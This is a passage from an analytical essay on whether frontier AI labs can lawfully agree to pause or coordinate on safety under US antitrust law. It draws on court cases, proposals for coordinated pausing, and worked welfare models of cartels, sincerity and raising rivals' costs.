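The Court left a small opening in a footnote, where it observed that judges had upheld some marketing restrictions meant to keep a product safe, provided the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. Few safety pacts would qualify, because a pact that had no effect on competition would hardly need a defence. The agreement to fit the device in the worked example might qualify if a court accepted that the higher price reflected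 the cost of the device and not weaker competition.

### Lawyers, colleges and athletes

In 1983 about 100 private lawyers did most of the court-appointed work for poor defendants in Washington, D.C. Their fees were capped at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. After the mayor told them the city had no money for an increase, about 90 percent of them stopped taking new cases. Within ten days officials feared the courts would break down, and the city raised both rates to $35.

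In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lawyers' boycott for higher fees was illegal per se. The justices were willing to assume that the old fees had been unreasonably low, that defendants now had better lawyers and that the city would not have paid more without the boycott. None of this changed the ruling, because they did not think it was their job to judge the social value of a price-fixing agreement.

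The ruling goes further than the engineers' case in one respect, since the Court assumed that the benefit was real. The benefit also went to people outside the sale, because the city paid the lawyers but the defendants they represented gained. The FTC estimated that the boycott cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, roughly what it had spent on these lawyers in 1982. Under the total-welfare version of the test, much of this cost would cancel out because it was a transfer from taxpayers to lawyers. Under the outsider version, a court would have to ask whether better legal defence was worth the taxpayers' money. The Supreme Court declined to make either comparison.

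A research pause would differ from the lawyers' boycott because its immediate aim would not be a higher price. The Court contrasted the lawyers with Black citizens in Mississippi who had boycotted white merchants and sought no special economic advantage. AI labs would fall between these two groups. They might sincerely fear a disaster, but they would also save money by not rushing their research, and they compete in the market they would be restraining.

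*United States v. Brown University* (1993) is the decision most favourable to a defence based on social benefits. From 1958, officials from a group of colleges, including MIT and the Ivy League, met to compare students admitted by more than one of them. They agreed to base aid only on need and settled how much each family should pay, so no college could outbid another for a gifted student. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* described this as a conspiracy to restrain price competition for students on financial aid. The colleges argued that the agreement let them concentrate their money on students who could not otherwise attend. Eight colleges settled, but MIT went to trial and lost.

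A federal appeals court reversed the judgment, according to MIT News' *Vest Hopes for Fresh Look at Antitrust Aid Case*. Two of the three judges held that financial aid was commerce, but that the trial court should have considered the colleges' social-welfare justifications under the full rule of reason. The third judge thought the Sherman Act did not apply to this kind of charity.

It is unclear how far the decision relaxes the rule. The majority suggested that the arrangement might "merely regulate competition in order to enhance it", which would be consistent with the engineers' case. If more students can afford to choose among colleges, the colleges in a sense face more competition. The students who gained and those who lost were also all customers, so the court did not have to weigh customers' losses against benefits to people who were not customers. The majority also said that MIT's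 nonprofit status would influence the result.

The dispute also shows that such a ruling may settle little about the facts. *Antitrust and Higher Education*, an economic study of the case, found that the colleges' agreement had no effect on the average tuition paid, which counts against the claim that they were raising revenue. But an average can hide losses to students whom a college would have liked to attract with a larger offer.

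*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) makes a broad reading of the Brown decision harder to defend. College athletes challenged limits that the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs college sport, placed on their benefits. The association argued that it deserved more lenient treatment because it pursued social aims beyond business. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, citing its earlier rulings against the engineers and the trial lawyers, and left any special exemption to Congress.

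The courts in that case did consider whether fans valued amateur sport, since rules that kept it amateur might give viewers a product they could not get elsewhere. On this approach, a social aim such as the safety of strangers counts to the extent that customers want it, which is roughly how ACM treated the welfare of chickens.

### Three ways to pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes it, evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and withholds related research. Other developers receive a warning and pause similar work. Everyone resumes once the danger has been investigated and adequate precautions are in place.

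Alaga and Schuett described three private versions of the scheme and one imposed by law. The legal risk depends mostly on what the labs promise each other.

| Version | What the labs commit to | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| **Shared auditor** | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any lab | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
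| **Pausing agreement** | All sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | High risk of per se illegality |
| **Legal requirement** | Whatever the law demands | No violation in complying |

Section 1 requires an agreement, so a lab that stops on its own does not violate it, even if its rivals then decide to stop as well. Courts have refused to find a conspiracy merely because competitors watch and match one another. But as in Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves little. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking every lab to pause for six months, but no lab paused.

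A promise a company makes alone can become an agreement when someone else has to accept it. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it would presumably need a rival's cooperation to assist that rival. Felstead thinks the arrangement could then look like two competitors agreeing to limit output.

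The shared auditor is meant to coordinate the labs without a contract between them. Each lab deals only with the auditor and must stop work when the results of objective tests require it. But one lab's failed test still halts another lab's work, and no lab would have much reason to sign unless it expected the others to. A court could therefore see the separate contracts as a single agreement among the labs, made through the auditor. Felstead suggests that the labs might still get rule-of-reason review by comparing themselves to sports teams, which must agree on rules before they have a game to sell. The comparison is loose because a lab can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

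The settlement that followed the Brown decision suggests a safer role for the auditor. Colleges could submit their aid offers to a third party, which would tell them whether other colleges were offering similar amounts, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Justice Dept settles antitrust case with MIT* (1994). They could not discuss individual offers or agree on the mix of grants, loans and work. An auditor might similarly tell every lab that a model had shown a dangerous capability and leave each to decide what to do. This would be easier to defend, but the labs would no longer be committed to pausing, so any pause would be voluntary.

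A signed agreement to pause carries the greatest risk. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead argues that the features that would make a pause work are the ones that would establish an illegal agreement. These include firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspection and some penalty for cheating. In court, each would help to prove that the labs had agreed and on what terms. The monthly sales reports that helped South African cement producers run their cartel would have been equally useful to a prosecutor.

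Felstead's point is strongest if the pause is illegal per se, because then proof of the agreement nearly decides the case. Under the rule of reason, some of the same features could help the labs, because a written trigger, a time limit and an independent inspector would show that the restriction covered a particular danger and ended with it. A vague understanding to go slowly would be harder to justify but also harder to prove, so present law gives labs some reason to prefer it even though it is less accountable.

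Labs would have a better chance in court if they attached the pause to a joint project. Suppose several labs pooled researchers and computing power to fix a dangerous capability and agreed not to release models that had it until they finished. A court might treat the delay as an ancillary restraint because it would support the shared work, as the baker's promise supported the sale of his shop. An agreement merely to stop would have no project to support, and neither would an agreement to keep subscription prices up so that every lab could afford safety research. Felstead expects courts to condemn the price agreement per se, and the welfare test gives the same result when applied to each restriction separately.

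Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have to show some benefit to competition, such as a product that customers preferred. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The Supreme Court had already considered public danger in the engineers' case, so a court would have to justify that leniency mainly by the size of the danger. Felstead also doubts that a company's lawyers would want to go through years of litigation to find out whether a court would be lenient.

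### Guidance, exemption or binding law

From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under them, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary to a genuine joint effort. They would also presume a collaboration lawful if it fell within a "safety zone". One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market. Another covered joint research that at least three other independent research efforts could replace.

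Neither zone suits a pact meant to stop a race. If every leading lab joins, the members hold most of the market and few independent efforts remain. Adding labs removes more of the danger but also moves the pact further outside the zones.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines as out of date. Andrew Ferguson dissented from the FTC's decision to withdraw them and later became the FTC's chair (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several other organizations asked for the guidance to cover AI. Labs can ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan, but an answer often takes months.

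Some evidence suggests that legal doubt already prevents useful cooperation. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, testified about distillation, in which one lab trains a model on the outputs of another's. He said that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony comes from an industry that wants more legal freedom to cooperate. Just Security also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, and changing antitrust law would not remove those.

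New guidance would help most with joint testing and warnings about dangerous behaviour, which Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold even without it. It would help less with a pause, because the agencies can decide not to sue but cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. They also cannot overrule the Supreme Court's view of safety as a defence.

Several proposals would therefore change the statute. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual losses. In the subscribers' example, that would reduce damages from $1.8 billion to $600 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses tied to specific dangers, with a time limit and a transparent process open to outside review.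 Others would copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. Just Security's article argues for such a safe harbour, and its authors' institute advised on a bill introduced in July 2026.

A group with an exemption can still be accused of being a cartel. American colleges later obtained an exemption that let them use a common method for assessing financial need. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the method had not significantly affected affordability or enrolment. *Elite Price Fixing* (Jacobs, 2024) describes a 2022 suit in which former students alleged that sixteen colleges in the exempt group had conspired to fix the net price of attending.

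Antitrust experts seem wary of exemptions in general. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* asked a panel whether competing AI firms that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. The most common answer was that the firms need no exemption but guidance would be useful. One respondent said industries have long used safety to excuse anticompetitive standards. Another thought any explicit coordination would require an exemption or guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted the answers without attribution and gave only a rough account of how common each view was, so the answers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many experts hold each view.

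One of the panel's objections shows a problem with the popular middle position. If existing law could approve a pause that suppresses competition because it makes people safer, judges and agencies would have to weigh safety against competition. The respondent thought that the engineers' case arguably forbids this and that the agencies lack the expertise for it. Guidance that avoided such weighing could support joint testing, but it would hardly change the legal status of a pause on its own.

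Another respondent preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. Felstead likewise considers the cleanest solution to be a statute requiring labs to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A statute also has advantages under the welfare test, because it can bind labs that would refuse to join a pact. Legislators can set the pace to benefit the public instead of to maximize the labs' joint profit, and can tax away any scarcity rent.

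A statute can still serve an industry at the public's expense, as the American peanut quotas did. It may also come too late. Congress passed the 2015 law on cyberattacks 20 months after the agencies issued guidance on the subject. In Gan's model, the whole takeoff period is shorter than that if the labs race.

American law protects companies that lobby together for a statute, even one that would restrict competition, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990) that it does not protect companies that jointly restrict output to pressure legislators to act. AI labs may therefore campaign together for a compulsory pause, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to stop work until Congress imposes one.

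## What happens when safety and profit motives are mixed

AI labs that campaign for a pause may fear a disaster, want a break from expensive research, or both. Their motives do not affect the welfare test, because M, B, E and H measure only what a pact does. In the worked example, a limit of 50 units raises total welfare by 250 whether the firms agreed to it for profit or for safety.

Motive still matters indirectly because it affects which pacts members propose, how strict a limit they choose, and how far others can trust their evidence.

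### A cartel with a conscience

In that example each unit does 30 of harm to the public, and a cartel that wants only profit makes 50 units, which maximizes (100 − Q) × Q. Now suppose the members feel responsible for the harm and subtract all of it from their profit before they decide. They maximize

(100 − Q) × Q − 30 × Q = (70 − Q) × Q,

which leads them to make 35 units at a price of c + 65.

| | Units | Consumer surplus | Harm | Members' rent | Total welfare | Outsiders |
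|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 100 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Ideal limit** | 70 | 2,450 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,450 | 350 |
| **Cartel that wants only profit** | 50 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,250 | −250 |
| **Cartel that subtracts the harm** | 35 | 612.5 | 1,050 | 2,275 | 1,837.5 | −437.5 |

The members with a conscience give up 225 of rent and spare the public 450 of harm, but buyers lose 637.5. Total welfare is lower than under either the greedy cartel or competition. The greedy cartel already makes less than the ideal 70 units to keep the price up, and concern for the public gives the members a second reason to cut output. Their mistake is to count what the public loses from each unit but not what buyers gain from it. They behave exactly like Buchanan's polluting monopolist when a government taxes it for the full harm.

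Total welfare is higher when members count less of the harm. If they count a fraction θ of it, they make 50 − 15θ units, and total welfare falls below the competitive level of 2,000 once θ exceeds two-thirds.

Concern for safety doesn't always lead members to cut output too far. If they maximize total welfare, they count buyers' gains in full and make the ideal 70 units. If they count all the harm but only a fraction λ of consumer surplus, they make 70 / (2 − λ) units. They then do as well as competition if λ is at least 0.25, and as well as the greedy cartel if λ is at least 0.6.

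A cartel's concern for harm also raises total welfare when the harm is large. If each unit did 80 of harm, the ideal output would be 20 units. The greedy cartel would still make 50, for a total welfare of −250, while the concerned cartel, which subtracts the harm from its profit, would make 10, for a total of 150. In a market of this shape, the concerned cartel produces higher total welfare than the greedy one if the harm per unit is more than two-thirds of the gap between the most any buyer would pay and the unit cost.

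Although concern for the harm worsens members' choice of quantity, it can improve their choice of method when a device that removes the harm is available. The device costs 10 a unit, and members who count more than a third of the harm value its removal at more than that, so they would rather fit it. Greedy members would never fit it. If the concerned members fit the device and still fix prices, total welfare is about 3,038, well above anything the greedy cartel achieves.

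Finally, the overshoot disappears if the firms keep competing on price and each treats the harm from its own units as a cost. Competition then brings the price to c + 30, and buyers take 70 units. But this requires every firm to feel responsible for its own share of the harm. A firm that cares only about the total has no reason to refuse an order, because a rival would fill it and the harm would be the same.

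Labs could slow down too much in the same way. In one extension of Gan's model, outsiders stand to gain 44 times the labs' combined stake from the finished technology. If they would also lose 100 times that stake in a catastrophe and 22.5 percent of it for each month of waiting, another month of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the hazard by at least 0.23 percent. Labs that consider only their own profits would require 0.25 percent, which is nearly right. Labs that also count the public's losses from a catastrophe, but not from waiting, would accept 0.08 percent and delay much too long.

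### Bootleggers and Baptists

Often, some people support a rule out of concern while others support it out of greed. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws, and so did bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally and gained from a day without legal competition. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

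Yandle was then executive director of the FTC. He had earlier reviewed proposed federal regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew a lot, and some of the regulated industries feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He concluded that firms often want regulation because it protects them from competition and new technology, and that they are most likely to get it when the rule addresses a real public worry.

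Sunday closing may still have been a good law even though bootleggers supported it, since it presumably kept some drinkers sober. But a bootlegger profits only from people who kept drinking, so his income roughly measures how much drinking the law moved elsewhere rather than prevented. A firm outside a safety pact that sells what the members have stopped selling is in a similar position, and its enthusiasm for the pact would suggest that sales are moving to it rather than stopping.

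In a safety pact, the "Baptist" who supports a restriction on principle and the "bootlegger" who supports it for profit may work for the same company. A researcher who fears a catastrophe and a finance director who wants to spend less on computing power can both vote for a pause. The question of the company's true motive may then have no useful answer.

Yandle also thought regulators had their own reasons to prefer crude rules. Officials required petrochemical plants to cut emissions from every smokestack by the same percentage, although a target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well at much lower cost. A uniform rule is easier to enforce and gives officials fewer chances to make mistakes. In the worked example, counting units is easier than inspecting devices, so an official who wanted to avoid trouble might also favour the limit that pays the members 2,100.

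He expected such rules to last because they come from a hard-won political bargain that the winners will defend. They tend to weaken only when something outside the bargain changes, such as technology, prices or what voters know. A slowdown might therefore last longer than the danger that justified it, which is a reason to give it an expiry date.

Yandle writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars have applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. Critics of the 2026 slowdown proposals similarly warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Because the idea fits so many rules, the fact that it fits a particular rule is only weak evidence against that rule.

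### The pacts nobody proposes

Yandle's story leads to a more general problem. Firms propose the safety pacts that are also profitable for them, so regulators see a biased sample of the pacts that would make people safer.

In the worked example, the best pact is the safety standard with price competition, but it earns the firms nothing. Firms that wanted only profit would therefore propose a limit of 50 units instead. A regulator who studied only the industry's proposals might come to believe that reducing the harm always requires a large price increase.

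The bias is in the sample as a whole and doesn't mean that every pact in it is bad. In the earlier example of labs that agree to wait a month, the members gained 30 both when the public gained 90 and when it gained 10. We could infer from their proposal that M was positive, but we would learn very little about H. The sensible response is to compare each proposal with pacts the firms could have suggested but didn't.

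A good reply is that a pact nobody profits from may not hold. Suppose two firms adopt the safety standard and split the market. One of them secretly removes the device, saves 10 a unit, cuts its price slightly and sells all 90 units, for a gain of almost 900. The other firm can retaliate only by returning to ordinary competition, where the cheat earns zero. It also earned zero under the pact, so even a very patient firm has nothing to lose by cheating.

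A small profit would be enough to hold them. Let the firms add a margin of x to the price of c + 10, so that buyers take 90 − x units. Assume that each firm values money one period ahead at 0.9 of money now and discovers cheating after one period. A loyal firm earns half of x(90 − x) in every period, which is worth ten times as much in total. A cheat earns (10 + x)(90 − x) once. Loyalty pays when

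5x ≥ 10 + x, or x ≥ 2.5.

With a margin of 2.5, outsiders still get about 3,828, compared with 2,000 under competition. The reply therefore justifies a margin of 2.5, whereas firms free to set prices together would choose 45. Outside enforcement could make even the margin of 2.5 unnecessary. If an inspector caught half of all cheats, a fine above 1,800 would deter them without any agreement on price.

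Members can also profit from a pact without taking anything from customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do this when pacing themselves protects their profits from a disaster. Patient firms can sustain this restraint more easily because they put more weight on the profits they could lose. Where the danger is too low for profit-seeking firms to want restraint, an agreement would need outside enforcement or members who cared about more than profit.

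The profit motive can also undo part of what a pact achieves. If safety audits made safety research more productive, labs in Gan's model would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would erase 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

### Agreeing on safety and agreeing on output

So far we have stipulated the members' motives and assumed that customers care only about price. But many customers will pay for products they consider responsible, which gives even a selfish firm a reason to invest in them. In *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) asked whether agreements between such firms would make them invest more.

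Their model has two firms. Each first chooses how sustainable to make its product and then chooses how much to sell. If firm 1 chooses a sustainability level of v₁, its margin over unit cost is

A + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. Every unit of v raises what buyers will pay by 1 and costs the firm rv²/2 in total. Schinkel and Spiegel compared competition throughout with agreements on sustainability alone, on output alone and on both. With A = 100, γ = 0.5 and r = 2, their formulas give these results:

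| | Sustainability level | Consumer surplus | Both firms' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition throughout** | 27.1 | 3,878 | 3,700 |
| **Agreement on sustainability alone** | 19.0 | 3,401 | 3,810 |
| **Agreement on output alone** | 33.3 | 2,963 | 3,704 |
| **Agreement on both** | 20.0 | 2,400 | 4,000 |

The firms invest least in sustainability when that is all they agree on. A greener product is profitable partly because it attracts the rival's customers, an effect called business stealing. Firms that decide together stop counting that gain, so they invest less. An agreement on output increases investment because it raises the profit on each customer. Each firm then tries harder to win customers, and a greener product is the only way left to do so.

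The ranking of investment holds throughout the basic model. Competition authorities have tended to do the opposite of what this ranking would support, considering agreements on sustainability while ruling out agreements on price or output. Washing machine makers did jointly raise their standard, but this doesn't contradict the model, because they did it by removing the cheap end of a range of products, and each firm in the model sells only one product.

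More investment doesn't necessarily help consumers. In the table, an agreement on output produces the greenest products but leaves consumers 915 worse off than competition does. Schinkel and Spiegel found that consumers can gain from such an agreement if the products are similar enough and investment is cheap enough, because the extra investment then raises demand so much that the firms sell more than they would under competition.

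Unfortunately, the firms would not want such an agreement. *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022) lets investment affect production costs as well and proves that any agreement on output that benefits consumers earns the firms less than competition, which is the selection argument in mathematical form. If r is 0.8 in the example, consumer surplus rises from 11,020 to 11,852, but each firm's profit falls from 2,122 to 741 because the two firms spend so much competing for customers.

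Requiring members to compensate consumers doesn't solve the problem. Under an agreement on sustainability alone, the firms would return to the competitive sustainability level of 27.1. Under an agreement on output, they would have to sell as much as they would under competition. They would then lower their sustainability level to 25.4, because greener products would no longer help a firm push its rival into selling less.

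In *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Schinkel and Leonard Treuren reported that direct agreements on responsibility reduce effort even among firms that care about responsibility for its own sake. They accepted that benefits to people outside the market might justify an agreement on output, but not one that lowers effort. According to the journal version, *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024), a higher compulsory standard that leaves competition in place always gives higher welfare within the market.

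### When customers do not pay for safety

All these models assume that customers will pay something for responsible products. This is plausible for some kinds of AI safety. A business will pay more for an AI agent that does not delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would hurt its competitors just as badly.

If customers pay nothing for safety, firms in Schinkel and Spiegel's model invest nothing in it under any arrangement. An agreement therefore cannot reduce that investment, so the main objection to coordinating on safety no longer applies. But selfish firms in the model then have no reason to agree to invest more. The case for letting them fix output also fails, because higher profit per customer encourages investment only in things that customers want.

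A shared danger can give firms a reason to invest more in safety when they decide together. Suppose an extra unit of safety at one lab lowers its rival's profit by t, because it attracts customers, and lowers the rival's expected damage by y. A lab that decides alone ignores both effects, whereas labs that decide together count both. Their agreement therefore raises investment in safety if y is larger than t and lowers it if y is smaller.

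Schinkel and Spiegel found something similar when they let one firm's investment improve the reputation of both. With γ at 0.5, a sustainability agreement raises investment if each firm's effort increases demand for its rival's product by more than a quarter of the amount it increases demand for its own. This kind of spillover would occur if customers read about an accident and couldn't remember which lab caused it.

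On this reasoning, which doesn't depend on the labs' sincerity, labs should keep competing over how reliable or well-behaved their products are, since customers notice these qualities and t is large. An agreement about dangerous experiments inside the labs is easier to defend, because customers hardly see them and an accident could hurt every member.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar division in a different way. In its model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Bad answers cost these businesses money through lost reputation or penalties, and both the businesses and the provider can pay for more safety training.

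Competition generally makes the travel agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. With three agencies, γ at 0.5 and accident costs that halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, his formulas imply that the agencies use 29 percent more data than they would choose jointly. They still use about 9 percent less than would maximize market welfare, which is consumers' gains plus profits. If the agencies agreed on how much to spend, that gap would widen.

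The provider may spend too little on safety because its negotiated fees don't cover the full value of its safety work to the agencies. Collectively, the agencies would be willing to pay for more of this work, but separate negotiations don't produce it. An agreement to fund it together could therefore be a genuine safety pact, even though the same agencies should not be allowed to agree on their own safety budgets.

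These conclusions do not carry over to a race between frontier labs. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and his main model has only one provider, so it leaves out competition between the kind of companies that would sign a slowdown. His measure of market welfare also does not include the harm accidents do to consumers. The model is better evidence about chatbots that give bad legal advice than about the dangers that prompted the 2026 proposals.

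### Evidence from interested members

The members of a pact usually know more than the regulator about the danger and the cost of reducing it. In the worked example, the ideal limit is 100 units minus the harm per unit. If the firms persuade the regulator that the harm is 50 instead of 30, the regulator's ideal limit falls from 70 units to 50, the limit the greedy cartel wanted.

Members seeking profit would also exaggerate the harm only up to a point. A claim that the harm is 80 would reduce output to 20 units and the members' rent to 1,600, less than they would earn by telling the truth. Exaggeration on that scale would probably come from fear or an honest mistake, but an unnecessarily strict limit hurts buyers whatever the reason for it.

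Hashimzade and colleagues modelled how a regulator might deal with firms that exaggerate the cost of adopting a clean technology. The true cost is either high or low, and only the firms know which. If the cost is high, they can pay for the technology only by agreeing on a high price. If it is low, environmentally aware customers would make adoption profitable without any agreement. The regulator decides whether to allow the agreement, and an inspector who later sees a high price decides whether to investigate.

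Let ρ be the probability that the cost is high, d the cost of an investigation and g the fine for an unjustified high price. The inspector never investigates if

ρ > (g − d) / g.

With a fine of 10 and an investigation cost of 2, investigating isn't worth the money if the authorities are more than 80 percent sure that the firms' costs are high. At 90 percent, then, firms with low costs always overcharge. At 60 percent, an inspector might investigate, and firms with low costs overcharge 37.5 percent of the time, provided the regulator allows the agreement at all. Members can therefore abuse their case for the agreement more safely when the authorities are more convinced by it.

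A promise to investigate every high price would remove the temptation entirely, but the inspector would pay for many investigations that found nothing. Hashimzade and colleagues found that when the authorities are fairly sure whether firms' costs are high or low, the promise is worthwhile if investigations are cheap. When the authorities are unsure, it is worthwhile if investigations are expensive, because firms would otherwise rely on the inspector's reluctance to pay for one.

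Their model assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth, which overstates what a regulator can learn. An accountant can probably establish what a safety device costs, but no investigation can establish the chance of an AI catastrophe as confidently. A regulator would therefore have to rely more on judging the members themselves.

### What an insincere member would refuse

Sincere and insincere members can make the same speeches, so speeches are weak evidence of motive. An act is stronger evidence if it leaves a sincere member better off than competition would, but not an insincere one. The table below shows how much two kinds of member would think they gained from each pact in the worked example, compared with competition.

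| Pact | Members who want only profit | Members who subtract all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit of 50, members keep the rent** | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| **Limit of 70, members keep the rent** | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| **Limit of 70, rent goes to a public fund** | 0 | 900 |
| **Tax of 30 a unit** | 0 | 900 |
| **Safety standard, prices agreed** | 2,025 | 5,025 |
| **Safety standard, price competition** | 0 | 3,000 |

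Sincere and insincere members both prefer the versions that make them money, so a lab's request to keep the rent doesn't show that it is insincere. A better test is whether the members would still sign if the rent went to the public. Giving it up costs both kinds the same 2,100, but sincere members still value the harm avoided. Insincere members would gain nothing by signing, so even a modest legal bill would deter them.

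Accepting a pact without rent still does not prove that a company is sincere about safety. A greedy company might give up the rent to improve its reputation or to avoid something worse, such as a stricter law. Suppose half of all applicants are sincere, and that 90 percent of the sincere ones and 20 percent of the others would accept such a pact. About 82 percent of those who accepted would then be sincere. A sincere lab might also refuse because it was too short of money to survive a pause.

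Support for a binding law is harder to interpret. A tax gives the firms no rent, so a company that campaigns for one has probably given up rent it could have sought. But a law that gave the 70 units free to existing producers would be worth 2,100 to them, and it would protect that income from cheats and newcomers better than a private agreement could. The bootleggers supported a binding law because they profited from it. A lab's support for regulation is good evidence of sincerity only if the rules would cost that lab at least as much as its rivals and would not give it the rent.

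A lab could sincerely want a common limit and still keep racing until it got one, because a lab that slows down alone achieves little and gives up much of its chance at the prize. Failure to slow down alone is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than critics might suppose.

A laboratory experiment gives some reason to care about the values of the people involved. In *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025) had participants play firms that could sell a "fair" or an "unfair" product. Each sale of the unfair product took money from a third person. Before the market opened, a separate test measured how much each participant cared about others. Some pairs of firms could then agree on which products to offer, while still competing on price.

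In the experiment, participants who cared more about others offered the fair product more often. Being able to coordinate increased sales of the fair product only among pairs who cared little about others. These pairs used coordination to sell different products from each other at higher prices. Over the whole sample, coordination had no significant effect on fair sales, prices, profits or consumer surplus. The firms were individuals playing for small stakes, so the experiment offers limited guidance on AI companies, but it suggests that who runs the firms can matter more than whether they are allowed to make an agreement.

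Even reliable evidence of sincerity would show only whether the members believe what they say. If the harm in the worked example is really 10 a unit, a limit of 70 does more damage than good, whether or not every member sincerely feared the worst and gave the rent away.

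## Restrictions that fall on entrants and open models

Almost every restriction discussed so far binds only the firms that agreed to it. The worked example also left out newcomers, so E, the change in what would-be entrants earn, was zero. Members' limits on themselves would normally help a newcomer. If members hold output at 70 units and the price rises to c + 30, a firm that can make the product for c + 15 has reason to enter, and its sales will push the price back down. But if the members can also raise the newcomer's costs, it may stay away. The entrant then forgoes its profit and buyers forgo the lower price, and both are losses to outsiders.

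### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm might prefer to raise its rivals' costs rather than sell below cost until they give up. Selling below cost loses money immediately, and faster for the larger firm, in return for later profits that may never come. When a rival's costs rise, it soon cuts its output, so the dominant firm can raise its price straight away, even if the rival stays in the market. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

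The strategy can pay even if the dominant firm's own costs rise. Its profit is sure to rise if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its average cost. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the theory has traditionally dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost, such as a yearly safety audit, can work the same way because a large firm spreads it over more sales.

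Take the demand from the worked example, and suppose that a large firm can make any number of units for c each, while a small firm can make up to 20 units for c + 15 each. The large firm sets the price and earns the most at c + 40, where buyers take 40 units from it and 20 from the small firm. The large firm then earns 1,600 and the small firm earns 500. If the large firm instead charged just under c + 15 to drive the small firm out, it would earn less than 1,275.

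Now suppose a law requires every producer to pay 600 for an audit. The small firm would have to recover 30 on each unit, but its margin is 25, so it leaves the market. The large firm raises its price to c + 50 and sells 50 units. After paying for its own audit, at 12 a unit, it earns 1,900, which is 300 more than before. Buyers lose 550. If the audit does nothing for safety, outsiders, including buyers and the small firm, lose 1,050 in total, and total welfare falls by 750.

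Salop and Scheffman suggested that courts ask whether such a strategy profits the dominant firm, injures its competitors and hurts consumers. The audit does all three. But their measure of total welfare, consumer surplus plus profits, leaves out the harm to the public that a safety audit is supposed to reduce.

### When the entrant is dangerous

Suppose each of the large firm's units does 30 of harm, and an audit removes all the harm from the audited firm's units. The table shows the changes relative to having no audits, for two possible levels of harm from the small firm's units.

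| | Large firm | Buyers and taxpayers | Small firm | Outsiders, if the small firm does 30 of harm a unit | Outsiders, if it does 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit for the large firm only** | −600 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| **Audit for both, and the small firm leaves** | 300 | −550 | −500 | 750 | 1,350 |
| **Audit for both, with a public grant of 100 to the small firm** | −600 | −100 | −500 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

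If both firms' products are equally harmful, outsiders are better off if the small firm is exempt than if it leaves the market. Its exit is better for them only if each of its units does more than 52.5 of harm. The grant keeps the small firm in the market and the price at c + 40, so covering the firm benefits outsiders once each of its units does more than 30 of harm.

The example may understate the case for covering entrants, because its small firm cannot grow, while an AI lab outside a pact can. Lawfare quotes a warning that labs cutting corners to catch up push everyone to go faster. Binding non-members is therefore not enough to condemn a rule, but it is a good reason to ask the rule's supporters for more evidence.

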